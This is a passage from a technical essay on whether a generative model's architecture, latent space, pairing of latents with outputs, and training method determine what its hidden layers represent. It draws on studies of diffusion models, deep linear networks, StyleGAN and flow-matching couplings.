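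One such condition is a shortage of data. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) describes an experiment where denoisers with different architectures learned from the same 1,000 CelebA pictures. Of the convolutional, local denoisers, one copied the training pictures and another produced heavily blurred faces. Both were local and had the same training data, so neither locality nor data statistics alone can explain the difference. The paper concludes that each architecture imposes its own output distribution and succeeds only if its inductive bias suits the data.

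This conflicts with a claim that architecture never matters, but not with the agreement that Wang and colleagues found. They used 30 times as many pictures, and their theory predicts that small training sets make even linear denoisers less consistent. The faces in the 1,000-picture experiment also differed in more than their pairing. A generator that produces copies and one that produces blurred faces have different output distributions, so no re-pairing could turn one into the other.

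When training data is scarce, a model's earlier training also affects its outputs. Zhang and colleagues trained a U-Net on CIFAR-100, then retrained only its attention layers on a small part of CIFAR-10, a related set of photographs. The resulting models copied less than networks trained from scratch on the same pictures, but they were also less reproducible. With a large training set, the earlier training made only a minor difference.

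Architecture can also affect the outputs when the inputs are unusual. Zhang and colleagues used trained models to fill in missing parts of CIFAR-10 pictures. U-Nets still agreed well with other U-Nets, and transformers with other transformers, but agreement between U-Nets and transformers dropped noticeably. In ordinary sampling, models of these kinds had agreed closely.

They suggest two possible causes. The method for filling in pictures uses the derivative of the network with respect to its input, which may depend on the architecture. Or the method may give the networks noisy pictures unlike any they were trained on, to which different architectures respond differently. The sensitivity fields that Lukoianov and colleagues measured are such derivatives, and they looked alike in a U-Net and a DiT trained on CIFAR-10. This makes the second cause somewhat more likely, although the derivatives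 for individual pictures could still differ, because the fields were averaged over 32 samples.

In either case, two networks with closely matching pairings can still be different functions. A diffusion model's pairing depends on the denoiser only along the paths that sampling follows from noise to picture, so two denoisers can differ elsewhere without changing any picture that ordinary sampling produces.

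### A generator that learns its own latents

In diffusion, a mathematical sampling rule limits the architecture's role. Bojanowski, Joulin and colleagues introduced a method without such a rule, Generative Latent Optimization (GLO), in *Optimizing the Latent Space of Generative Networks* (2017). They removed the discriminator to find out how much of the success of GANs comes from the convolutional generator and how much from training against a discriminator.

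GLO gives every training picture $x_i$ its own latent vector $z_i$ and treats the numbers in that vector as adjustable parameters. Training changes the latents and the weights $\theta$ of the generator together in order to solve

$$\min_{\theta,\, z_1, \dots, z_N} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(G_\theta(z_i), x_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures the difference between the generated picture and the original, and each latent has to stay within a ball of fixed size. There is no encoder, and no prior constrains the distribution of the latents during training. To make new pictures, one fits a simple distribution such as a Gaussian to the learned latents and draws from it.

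The objective alone hardly restricts the pairing. If a generator is flexible enough to reproduce every training picture from any set of distinct latents, one could shuffle the latents among the pictures at random, retrain the generator, and reach the same error. Yet GLO did not produce a random arrangement. Moving between the latents of two pictures gave a meaningful transition, and adding and subtracting latents changed attributes much as it does in GANs.

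Some of this order probably arises because the generator and the latents adjust to each other. At each update, gradient descent moves $z_i$ in the direction that makes the current generator's output more like $x_i$. The latents of two similar pictures tend to move towards regions where the generator already makes pictures of that kind. Because the generator's output changes gradually with the latent, neighbouring latents are also paired with similar pictures. The network thus influences the pairing, even though the objective only measures how well it reconstructs the data.

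The specific role of convolution is harder to establish because any network whose output varies smoothly with its input could have a similar effect on the latents. The latents' starting positions also matter. Bojanowski and colleagues could begin from random latents or from the principal components of the pictures, which place similar pictures near each other before training starts. To isolate the architecture's effect, one would have to train generators with different architectures on the same pictures from the same starting latents and compare where each picture's latent ends up.

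## Whether a fixed pairing determines the hidden layers

The third premise is that the pairing determines what the hidden layers represent. The next layer can undo any invertible change to a hidden layer, so the premise can be true only if training consistently selects similar ways of splitting the function into layers. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the split a network learns depends on its starting weights and its training. Researchers can calculate the split that training selects for networks made of linear layers.

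### Strength by layer in a linear generator

Let a generator consist of $L$ linear layers with nothing between them, so that

$$G(z) = W_L \cdots W_2 W_1 z = Mz.$$

The latent $z$ comes from a standard Gaussian, and $M$ is an invertible square matrix. The singular value decomposition $M = U S V^\top$ splits $M$ into a rotation of the latent, a stretch of each coordinate by a singular value $s$, and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). Each singular value is the standard deviation of one independent component of the pictures. For example, overall brightness might have $s = 4$ and left-right contrast $s = 1$.

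The layers together must stretch brightness by 4, but the function doesn't specify how much each layer contributes. A network is *balanced* if every pair of neighbouring layers satisfies

$$W_{\ell+1}^\top W_{\ell+1} = W_\ell W_\ell^\top.$$

The right-hand side measures how much layer $\ell$ amplifies each direction of its output, and the left-hand side measures how much the next layer amplifies the same direction. When the two sides are equal, all layers have the same singular values and their directions align. The stretch $s$ is then a product of $L$ equal factors of $s^{1/L}$, one from each layer. After layer $\ell$, the component has a standard deviation, or *strength*, of $s^{\ell/L}$.

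Every layer is invertible, so a perfectly precise probe could read both components without error anywhere in the network. Differences appear once the measurement is noisy. If independent noise of variance 1 disturbs each activation, the best linear readout recovers a share $a^2/(a^2 + 1)$ of the variation in a component of strength $a$. For four balanced layers, this gives a simple depth profile:

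| Layer | Strength, $s = 4$ | Strength, $s = 1$ | Share recovered, $s = 4$ | Share recovered, $s = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 2.83 | 1 | 89% | 50% |
| 4 (picture) | 4 | 1 | 94% | 50% |

The same calculation shows how similar two pictures are at each layer. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two pictures and $\Sigma = MM^\top$ the covariance of the pictures. The dot product of their activations after layer $\ell$ is

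$$h_\ell(x)^\top h_\ell(x') = x^\top \Sigma^{\ell/L - 1} x'.$$

At the output, the exponent is zero and the formula gives the ordinary dot product of the pictures. The closer a layer is to the latent, the less weight the formula gives to the directions in which the pictures vary most. The formula depends only on the data covariance and the relative depth $\ell/L$, so layer 2 of a four-layer network matches layer 4 of an eight-layer network, as the claim about architecture would predict.

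Rotating the latent replaces $M$ with $MR$ for some rotation $R$. The covariance stays the same, since $MRR^\top M^\top = MM^\top$, so any two given pictures are as similar as before at every layer. With a standard Gaussian prior, rotations and reflections are the only re-pairings that keep the generator linear. None of them changes the depth profile, although the argument implies that a change of pairing should. In this network, the profile depends on the data and the prior.

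### When training reaches balance

One route to balance is a small start. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, recall a known property of gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. For every pair of neighbouring linear layers, the difference

$$W_{\ell+1}^\top W_{\ell+1} - W_\ell W_\ell^\top$$

keeps its initial value throughout training. If the weights start out balanced, they stay balanced. If they start out tiny, the difference is tiny too, and it stays tiny while the weights themselves grow to their final size. A network with large, unbalanced starting weights keeps its imbalance.

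The other route is weight decay, a penalty on the sum of all squared weights. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that with this penalty, a network of two linear layers is balanced at every point where training could come to rest. The paper also reports that without the penalty, two runs of gradient flow from random starting weights almost surely end with different similarities between the inputs in their hidden layers.

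The reason weight decay has this effect takes only a few lines. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $W_2 W_1$, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of the penalty. At a resting point, both layers' gradients vanish:

$$W_2^\top g + 2\lambda W_1 = 0, \qquad g W_1^\top + 2\lambda W_2 = 0.$$

Multiplying the first equation on the right by $W_1^\top$ and the second on the left by $W_2^\top$ gives two expressions for $W_2^\top g W_1^\top$, so $W_1 W_1^\top = W_2^\top W_2$.

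### Reversing the hidden strengths

Balance is a property of the weights, and the pairing does not imply it. Take two layers and the same two components. The balanced solution is

$$W_1 = W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the hidden strengths are 2 and 1. Now multiply the hidden layer by $\text{diag}(1/2, 2)$ and undo this in the next layer. The new weights are $W_1 = \text{diag}(1, 2)$ and $W_2 = \text{diag}(4, 1/2)$. Their product is still $\text{diag}(4, 1)$, so every latent leads to the same picture as before, but the hidden strengths are now 1 and 2. With the noisy readout, brightness falls from 80% to 50% and contrast rises from 50% to 80%.

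These two networks have the same architecture, latent space, pairing and data, but the order of the components in the hidden layer is reversed. The premise is therefore false as a claim about all networks that compute a given function.

Training can also produce the reversed network, in which the difference $W_2^\top W_2 - W_1 W_1^\top$ is $\text{diag}(15, -3.75)$. Gradient flow preserves this difference. If it starts from diagonal, positive weights with this difference and learns the function, it has to end at the reversed network's weights, because no other positive numbers give both the difference and the function. Weight decay would rule this solution out, because its squared weights add up to 21.25, while those of the balanced network add up to 10.

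A noiseless linear probe would be equally accurate in both networks. But with nonlinear layers, the swirl that hid the tree in the latent could instead act on a hidden layer and hide the tree there, as long as later layers could reverse it.

### Function and representation in two-layer networks

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out all the optimal solutions for two-layer linear networks whose hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers. Their analysis covers data whose inputs are correlated or partly irrelevant to the task, and it doesn't depend on how training arrives at a solution. They described each hidden layer by its *representational similarity matrix*, the table of dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs.

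Without further restrictions, the hidden layer can take almost any form. Braun and colleagues showed this with a network that learns where 16 items belong in a hierarchy, for instance that a pea is a plant and is alive. They found optimal weights for which the items' hidden activations, displayed together, form a picture of an elephant. The layer's similarity matrix has a clear structure, but it does not reflect the hierarchy. They call such representations *task-agnostic*.

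However, if we accept only the solutions with the smallest total squared weights, each layer contributes $\sqrt{s}$ to every component, as in the balanced network, and the hidden layer is unique up to rotation and reflection. The training data then determine its similarity matrix, which makes the representation *task-specific*. A second rule, which minimises the size of the hidden activations plus that of the output weights, also gives a unique similarity matrix. The two matrices generally differ, but they are the same when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A standard Gaussian latent meets this condition by design, so both rules give a linear generator the same matrix.

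Braun and colleagues then asked whether a network would have a practical reason to use a task-specific representation. Better performance on new data cannot be the reason, because it depends only on the function. Noise in the inputs doesn't help either. If independent noise of variance $\sigma_x^2$ disturbs each input, the expected loss is

$$\frac{\sigma_x^2}{2}\,\|W_2 W_1\|_F^2 + \text{constant},$$

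where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Only the product of the layers appears, so every split does equally well.

Noise in the weights is different. An error in $W_2$ acts on the hidden activations and does more damage when they are large. An error in $W_1$ passes through $W_2$ and does more damage when $W_2$ is large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\Big(\|W_1 X\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2\Big) + \text{constant},$$

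where the columns of $X$ are the $P$ training inputs. For a linear generator, a component with hidden strength $a$ needs an output weight of $s/a$. If both kinds of error count equally, it costs $a^2 + s^2/a^2$, which is smallest at $a = \sqrt{s}$. The components in the example then return to strengths of 2 and 1. Weighting the errors differently would multiply both strengths by the same factor. A network that must tolerate noisy weights therefore has a reason to use the balanced split.

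This explains why similar representations might be common, but the function alone still doesn't determine the hidden layer. The added requirement of robustness selects the representation. Braun and colleagues describe this requirement as an inductive bias and warn against assuming that networks with similar functions have similar representations.

### Simulations with a nonlinear network

No comparable list of solutions exists for nonlinear networks in general. Braun and colleagues instead trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons to classify MNIST digits, starting from small weights. The neurons were rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. In one trained network, they changed the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training pictures together resembled a picture of two elephants. While doing so, they required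 the predicted digit to stay the same for every training picture.

The elephants show how much freedom a classifier has, but a generator probably has less. The simulation preserved only the predicted class, one of ten, and the network's raw outputs could change, whereas a re-split generator would have to preserve every pixel.

Other changes in the same study preserve the network's function exactly: multiplying the weights into a ReLU by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number, duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, or adding neurons whose outgoing weights are zero. These changes alone produced a task-agnostic similarity matrix. Across eight starting points, the altered networks were less robust to noise in their weights than the originals, though duplicating neurons reduced robustness less than the other changes because the copies'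 errors partly averaged out. The linear result about weight noise therefore holds at least qualitatively in a small nonlinear network.

The effect of these changes on a probe would vary. Adding unused neurons can distort the similarity matrix without making any concept harder to read, because a probe can ignore the extra neurons. Two studies of the same generators could therefore disagree about whether a layer has changed if one compared similarity matrices and the other compared probe accuracy.

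### Gradient noise favours a different split

In practice, training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes finite steps and estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. To a first approximation, SGD behaves as if the loss contained an extra penalty proportional to the average squared size of the batch gradient. Solutions that compute the same function have the same original loss, but their penalties can differ, so SGD can favor some of them over others.

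Arditi and colleagues show the effect in a network with two weights, which multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$. The network is trained on noisy examples of the identity function, so any pair with $w_1 w_2 = 1$ is optimal. When the input and noise have variance 1, the average squared gradient for a single example at these pairs is $4(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, which is smallest when both weights are 1 or both are −1. In their experiments, SGD quickly found a pair with the right product, then drifted along the curve of equivalent solutions until it reached one of these two points. Gradient flow would have stopped at the first optimal pair it reached.

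Ziyin and Chuang use the same penalty to prove a strict version of the Platonic representation hypothesis, the conjecture that large models trained separately arrive at similar representations. Their networks are *embedded* deep linear networks,

$$f(x) = M^O W_D \cdots W_1 M^I x,$$

in which training changes only the $D$ matrices in the middle. The outer matrices are invertible and stay fixed, and they stand in for the rest of a larger network. The targets are a linear function of the input plus noise that affects every output direction and is independent of the input. No layer may be too narrow to represent the target function.

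Ziyin and Chuang call two layers *aligned* if the dot product between the activations for any two inputs is the same in both layers, up to a constant factor. The theorem compares two such networks, which may differ in depth, width, outer matrices and starting weights. Each network's inputs may also have undergone a different invertible linear transformation. If each network has the smallest gradient penalty among all solutions that minimise its loss, every hidden layer of one is aligned with every hidden layer of the other. The proof doesn't show that SGD always reaches these solutions, but Ziyin and Chuang report that experiments with deep linear networks have confirmed the alignment.

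For depth and width, this is just what the claim about architecture needs. But the theorem also says that all hidden layers within one network are aligned with each other, so the depth profile is flat between the first hidden layer and the last. Applied to the four-layer generator, with the same amount of noise in every output direction, it gives a different profile from the balanced solution:

| What selects the split | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Picture |
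|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small starting weights or weak weight decay | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 | 4 |
| Gradient noise | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Each entry is the strength of the $s = 4$ component divided by the strength of the $s = 1$ component. The architecture, latent space and pairing are the same in both rows, so the difference comes from the training method alone.

In between lies a continuum. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, proved that for any two layers $i$ and $j$ of a ReLU network without skip connections, a minimum of the penalised loss satisfies

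$$\eta\big(\mathbb{E}\|g_i\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\|g_j\|^2\big) = 4\gamma\big(\|W_i\|_F^2 - \|W_j\|_F^2\big),$$

where $g_i$ is the batch gradient for layer $i$, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\gamma$ the strength of weight decay. Without weight decay, the gradients have to balance, and with a vanishing learning rate, the weights do. Ordinary settings of both give a compromise, so two developers who train the same generator with different settings may get different hidden layers.

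Noise in the targets also affects the hidden layers. Arditi and colleagues found that in a two-layer linear network that learns the identity, a direction's strength in the hidden layer is the fourth root of its noise variance. A direction with 16 times the noise variance of another is therefore twice as strong in the hidden layer, although the identity leaves both unchanged. Networks with 16 dimensions closely followed this rule. In a three-layer network, the noise affected the singular values of only the outer two layers, and the middle layer amplified all directions equally.

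### Conditions that break the alignment

Ziyin and Chuang list several ways in which their result fails, and most of them occur in ordinary training. Weight decay is one. Suppose the latent of the two-layer generator is stretched by a factor of 4 along the coordinate that controls contrast, and the network learns to produce the same pictures from the stretched latents. Under weak weight decay, the hidden strengths change from 2 and 1 to 2 and 2. Under gradient noise alone, their ratio stays at 2 to 1. Whether a change of latent space reaches the hidden layers thus depends on the training method, even in this simple network. (The stretch alters the prior, so it is not a re-pairing.)

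Transforming the outputs breaks the alignment even under gradient noise. Doubling the scale of a component in the pictures, including its noise, doubles its strength in the hidden layers relative to the other components. Ziyin and Chuang note that nobody has tested this prediction. A latent diffusion model outputs autoencoder codes, and a new autoencoder would change them in a more complicated, nonlinear way.

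The theorem also requires the errors that remain after perfect training to be independent of the input, but the errors of a diffusion model's denoiser usually depend on it. In the earlier example with one white and one black training picture, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the two noisy pixels add up to 0, the two pictures are equally likely, and the error of the best estimate has a variance of 1 per pixel. If they add up to 4, the picture is almost certainly white, and the variance is about 0.001. This dependence disappears only for special data, such as Gaussian data. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to diffusion training on photographs, even if the network were linear.

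The alignment also fails when training follows gradient flow, when it stops at a saddle point (where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall), and when the two networks' data contain different information. Finally, the aligned solution may lie where the loss curves too sharply for SGD to settle at the given learning rate.

Ziyin and Chuang cite an alignment score of about 0.2 for real trained networks, far below the 1 that their theorem predicts.

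### Nonlinear layers

In a linear generator, each component only grows or shrinks from layer to layer, so a concept is linearly readable in a hidden layer only if it was already linearly readable in the latent. The calculation can explain why strong components dominate later layers, but not how a network turns Gaussian noise into activations in which a probe can detect trees.

ReLU networks share part of the linear networks' ambiguity. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer that learn a linear function of Gaussian inputs. Suppose the target is $2x_1$. Two neurons are enough, because $\text{ReLU}(2x_1) - \text{ReLU}(-2x_1) = 2x_1$, and with only two neurons, both must respond to $x_1$ alone. With four, the network could instead use

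$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),$$

which also equals $2x_1$ for every input. A linear probe can read $x_2$ perfectly from these four neurons, but not at all from the two.

Every such solution has zero loss and zero gradient, so SGD would stay at whichever one it started from. Yet Tsikouras and colleagues proved that SGD from sufficiently small starting weights turns every neuron towards the target direction or its opposite, for any width. While the weights are tiny, the network's output is negligible, so the target pulls each neuron in the same way regardless of its angle, and the neurons align before they grow. How much each neuron then contributes to the output depends on the starting weights.

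Widening the network from two neurons to four removed the guarantee that the function fixes the representation, but small starting weights restored most of it. This supports the premise on the condition that training starts from small weights. However, the target function outputs a single number that depends on only one direction of the input. The hidden layer could drop $x_2$ because the output didn't depend on it, while an image generator has much less to discard.

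### Convolutions, attention and skip connections

A convolutional layer limits how a function can be re-split between layers. If a transformation $A$ of the hidden layer mixes distant positions, $A W_1$ is generally not a convolution with a small filter, so the layer can't compute it. Transformations that mix channels in the same way at every position are still possible if there is no ReLU between the layers. So even among networks that can all compute a given pairing, the architecture determines which hidden layers are possible.

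The linear theory applies directly to one pair of matrices in an attention layer, the query and key matrices, whose product the layer uses to compare positions. Ziyin and Chuang point out that their balance condition for gradients holds for this pair. But the condition covers only that product. The way attention moves information between positions also changes from one picture to the next, and no fixed matrix can describe that change.

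How skip connections affect the split depends on details of the network's form. Arditi and colleagues trained linear layers of the form $h + Wh$ on the identity function, which the network can compute with all its weights at zero. SGD generally found other solutions. When they wrote each $W$ as a product of two matrices, $AB$, the learned part of every layer shrank to zero, even without weight decay. The factoring didn't change the data or the functions the network could compute, but when the noise in the targets was unequal, it changed how strong each direction was in the hidden layer. The learned part also collapsed in blocks with a ReLU between the two matrices. These results are direct evidence against the strong form of the claim, although only for toy networks. Arditi and colleagues add that their predictions were less accurate when the inputs and the noise varied along different axes,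 and that they don't yet know when the penalty predicts the outcome of SGD.

The long skip connections of a U-Net mean that the pairing determines even less about any one layer. In a plain chain of layers, every hidden layer must carry all the information needed to produce the picture, but the later layers of a U-Net also receive activations from before the bottleneck. Two U-Nets could therefore produce the same pictures even if only one of them carried information about colour at the bottleneck. In a diffusion model, the pairing constrains the denoiser only along the sampling paths, so it does not fully determine the function the network computes, let alone how the layers divide up that computation.

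The hidden layers can also depend on the optimiser. Many developers train image generators with Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. Ziyin and colleagues note that separate scaling would generally break even the rotational symmetry that remains under SGD, so Adam can favour particular axes of a hidden layer. That could considerably change a count of object units like the one in *GAN Dissection*.

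## Changing the latent space while keeping the architecture

If the last step of the argument is right, changing the latent space or its pairing with outputs will shift the depth profile even if the network stays the same. Developers of image generators often make such changes to improve the pictures or speed up sampling. Their experiments only partly test this prediction, because most measure picture quality or a probe's accuracy at a single layer.

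### Taking a diffusion transformer apart

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning*, studied which parts of a modern diffusion model help it represent what a picture contains. They changed a 24-block DiT step by step into a denoising autoencoder, an older kind of network that removes noise from pictures but isn't meant to generate them. After each change, they trained the network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then averaged the activations of block 12 over all positions and trained a linear probe on these averages to predict the picture's class.

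The first few changes affected the inputs, the autoencoder and the noise schedule. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares generated pictures with real ones, and a lower score is better.

| Change, added to those above it | Probe accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original DiT | 57.5% | 11.6 |
| No class label as input | 62.5% | 30.9 |
| Autoencoder trained without a perceptual loss | 58.4% | 54.3 |
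| Autoencoder trained without a discriminator | 59.0% | 75.6 |
| More training on lightly noised pictures | 63.4% | 93.2 |

The pictures got worse at every step, yet the accuracy ended higher than it began. FID alone is therefore poor evidence about concept representations.

Chen and colleagues suspect that a network given the class label has less need to infer the class. The perceptual loss compares reconstructed images with the originals using a network trained to classify ImageNet. Removing this loss lowered the score by four points even though the autoencoder's code stayed the same size, so the code's content matters too.

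They then replaced the convolutional VAE with three simpler encoders. Each cuts the picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and uses a linear map to turn the 768 numbers of a patch into $d$ numbers. The three were a linear VAE, a linear autoencoder without the prior term, and principal component analysis (PCA), which requires no gradient-based training. Accuracy depended on $d$ in a similar way for all four encoders and was highest when $d$ was 16 or 32. The convolutional VAE reached 63.4% and PCA 65.1%.

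In a further test, Chen and colleagues gave the transformer raw pixels, with no encoder. They shrank the pictures to different sizes but always cut them into 256 patches, which gave 768, 192, 48 or 12 numbers per patch. The best result came at 48 numbers per patch, while accuracy at 768 was only 23.6%.

Changing what the transformer denoised shifted the accuracy by about 40 points, although the network's blocks stayed the same. By comparison, a larger encoder raised the final model's accuracy from 60.3% to 70.9%. This fits the weak form of the claim, in which architecture matters less than the latent space. But the comparison is between an extreme choice of latent space (full-resolution pixels) and a mild change of architecture (a larger transformer).

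### The directions of the noise

A small array of inputs isn't what helps. Let the rows of $V$ be the $d$ leading principal directions of the patches, so that a patch $x$ has the code $Vx$. Chen and colleagues added noise $\varepsilon$ to the code and converted the result back into pixels:

$$V^\top(Vx + \sigma\varepsilon) = V^\top V x + \sigma V^\top \varepsilon.$$

A transformer given these full-size pictures reached 63.6%, the same as one given the codes. This is expected because the transformer's first linear layer can turn the pictures back into codes. With $d = 768$, $V^\top V$ is the identity and $V^\top\varepsilon$ is ordinary pixel noise. With $d = 16$, the noise stays within the 16 directions in which patches vary most, and the input lacks the other 752.

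Chen and colleagues argue that heavy noise in the code makes it hard to restore a patch from its immediate surroundings, so the network has to learn what the whole picture shows. When they also had it predict the original picture, including the missing detail, the accuracy was 64.5%.

The comparison with raw pixels isn't perfectly controlled, because the pixel model predicted the noise and the later models predicted the clean picture. The pixel model's hidden layers may have used capacity to represent 768 numbers of noise per patch, which don't help to recognise a dog.

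They also probed other blocks of one trained model and found that accuracy was highest at block 12, the halfway point. They did not report this comparison across blocks for each encoder, so with raw pixels the class might be easier to read at block 6 or block 20 than at block 12. Their results establish that the autoencoder latent strongly affects how readable the class is at one layer, but not that it changes which layer is most readable.

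### Autoencoders trained to withstand noise

Later work has looked for autoencoders that make generation easier. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Denoising Makes Good Tokenizers*, reasoned that a generator that learns by removing noise should benefit from a code that remains useful when it is noisy. While training their autoencoder, l-DeTok, they replaced each code $x$ with

$$x' = (1 - \tau)x + \tau\varepsilon,$$

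where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\tau$ a random number between 0 and 1. The decoder had to restore the clean picture from $x'$. They could also hide a random share of the picture's patches from the encoder. Both kinds of damage stop once training ends.

They tested the code in six existing generators without changing the architectures. Three were diffusion-type transformers, and three were autoregressive models, which fill in missing parts of a code from the parts already present. In a controlled comparison, adding noise during the autoencoder's training lowered FID from 6.97 to 5.56 for SiT-B, a diffusion-type transformer, and from 3.31 to 2.77 for MAR-B, an autoregressive model.

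The effect of a latent space can depend on the generator that uses it. When Yang, Li and colleagues added noise to the code without shrinking the code, MAR improved but SiT did not. More generally, they found that improvements for diffusion-type models don't always carry over to autoregressive ones. Such differences make it harder to say whether the latent space or the generator matters more.

These comparisons measure picture quality, but Chen and colleagues saw quality and probe accuracy move in opposite directions. Other recent autoencoders, such as VA-VAE, are trained so that their codes match the features of DINOv2, a network that learned to recognise what pictures show. If "dog" is already easy to read from such a code, the generator may represent dogs at different layers than it would with an ordinary code. Comparing depth profiles could test this, but comparing FID scores can't.

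### The two latent spaces of StyleGAN

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) measured how readable concepts are at two depths of one GAN, StyleGAN. In StyleGAN, an eight-layer mapping network turns the noise latent $z$ into the intermediate vector $w$. The study compared how well a linear classifier could read 40 facial attributes from the space of $z$, called $Z$, and from the space of $w$, called $W$.

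For each attribute, they generated 200,000 faces, had a separate network label them, and kept the half with the most confident labels. They fitted a linear classifier to the latents and computed $H(Y_i|X_i)$, the uncertainty about label $Y_i$ that remains when one knows the classifier's prediction $X_i$. The *separability score* combines all the attributes:

$$\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{40} H(Y_i|X_i)\Big).$$

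Perfect classifiers would give a score of 1, and higher scores are worse. Because the score is exponential, small differences in uncertainty produce large differences in the score. A score of 10.78 means an average uncertainty of 0.059 per attribute, and a score of 170.29 means 0.128. A useless classifier for an attribute that half the faces have would leave an uncertainty of 0.693.

Karras and colleagues tested StyleGAN and a traditional generator, in which the latent enters only at the first layer.

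| Generator | Layers in mapping network | Latent space | Separability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 0 | $Z$ | 10.78 |
| Traditional | 8 | $Z$ | 170.29 |
| Traditional | 8 | $W$ | 6.52 |
| StyleGAN | 0 | $Z$ | 9.88 |
| StyleGAN | 1 | $W$ | 6.81 |
| StyleGAN | 2 | $W$ | 6.25 |
| StyleGAN | 8 | $W$ | 3.79 |

Karras and colleagues attribute the difference between $Z$ and $W$ to the fixed prior on $z$. Suppose the training pictures contain no men with long hair. A Gaussian prior leaves no region of $Z$ empty for the missing combination, so the function from $z$ to the picture has to curve so that no $z$ produces it. The distribution of $w$ has no prescribed form, so the mapping network can leave a gap in $W$ and keep the directions for sex and hair length straight.

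If we count layers from $z$, the vector $w$ is the activation of the eighth layer. In the traditional generator with a mapping network, the attributes are hard to read from $z$ and much easier to read from $w$, which gives a depth profile with two points. According to Karras and colleagues, the fixed prior is partly responsible for this difference, as the claim would predict.

The same table is also evidence against the premise that the data and latent space fix the pairing. Adding eight layers to the traditional generator changed the score for $Z$ from 10.78 to 170.29, even though the prior and the training pictures stayed the same. FID changed only from 5.25 to 4.87, so the output distributions were probably similar. The added layers seem to have allowed a more tangled pairing, much as a few layers in front of a generator could compute the swirl that hides the trees. But Karras and colleagues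 give only one score for each design, so we don't know how much the scores vary between training runs.

### Training couplings

A new training coupling leaves the prior, the pictures and the network unchanged. Its effect is easiest to see in *flow matching*, a close relative of diffusion. Training takes a noise sample $z$ and a picture $x$, picks a point on the straight line between them,

$$x_t = (1 - t)z + tx,$$

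and asks the network for the velocity $x - z$. Lines from different pairs can pass through the same point, so the best answer is an average over them:

$$v^*(x_t, t) = \mathbb{E}[x - z \mid x_t].$$

The trained generator starts at a noise sample and follows $v^*$ from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$. A different coupling changes the average, so it can change where the sample ends up.

*Independent matching* draws $z$ and $x$ separately. The lines cross a great deal, and the averaged velocities lead along curved paths, which take many steps to follow accurately. *Optimal transport* instead chooses the pairs with the smallest total squared distance. Klein, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *On Fitting Flow Models with Large Sinkhorn Couplings*, treat both as the ends of one scale. For a table $P$ of matching probabilities between $n$ noise samples and $n$ pictures, with entropy $H(P)$, they define

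$$\mathcal{E}(P) = \frac{H(P)}{\log n} - 1.$$

The value is 0 when every noise sample has exactly one partner and 1 when all partners are equally likely. Klein and colleagues matched up to about two million samples at a time, where earlier work had typically used 256, and obtained better generators with large batches and values near 0. They point out that such methods can choose the pairs before training and without reference to the network. This is useful for an experiment that must keep the architecture fixed.

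Kong, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *AlignFlow*, match the entire noise distribution with the training set instead of working in batches. Their rule sends $z$ to the training picture $x_i$ with the smallest value of

$$\|z - x_i\|^2 - g_i,$$

and they adjust the weights $g_i$ until every picture receives an equal share of the noise. Each noise sample then always has the same partner. For the earlier training set of one white and one black picture, the weights are equal, and the rule sends noise with a positive sum to the white picture. The ideal denoiser led to exactly the same pairing, so a new coupling doesn't guarantee a new pairing.

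In *Beyond Optimal Transport* (Lin, Yao and Liu, 2025), the network influences the coupling. Lin and colleagues observed that the geometrically closest pairs aren't always the easiest to learn, because neighbouring noise samples may have partners in very different directions. They form random pairs, measure the network's current error on each, and give more weight to the pairs with the lowest errors. Two architectures could therefore produce different couplings, so this method would be a poor choice for separating the effect of architecture from that of the pairing.

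A trained normalizing flow can also supply the pairs. In the earlier example with two correlated pixels, a perfectly trained flow-matching model with independent matching has the same pairing as exact diffusion, and optimal transport leads to that pairing too, because the data are Gaussian. If a triangular flow supplies the pairs instead, the lines joining latents to outputs never meet, so the new model can follow each line exactly and learns the flow's pairing.

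However, a coupling cannot impose every pairing. If the data are standard Gaussian and training always matches $z$ with $-z$, the lines between the pairs all pass through the origin at $t = 1/2$. The network receives the same input for every line at that point, so it can't reproduce the prescribed pairing.

### What a coupling requires of the hidden layers

The coupling also changes what the network has to compute at a given moment of sampling. With independent matching, the noise at $t = 0$ provides no information about its partner, so the best answer is

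$$v^*(z, 0) = \mathbb{E}[x] - z,$$

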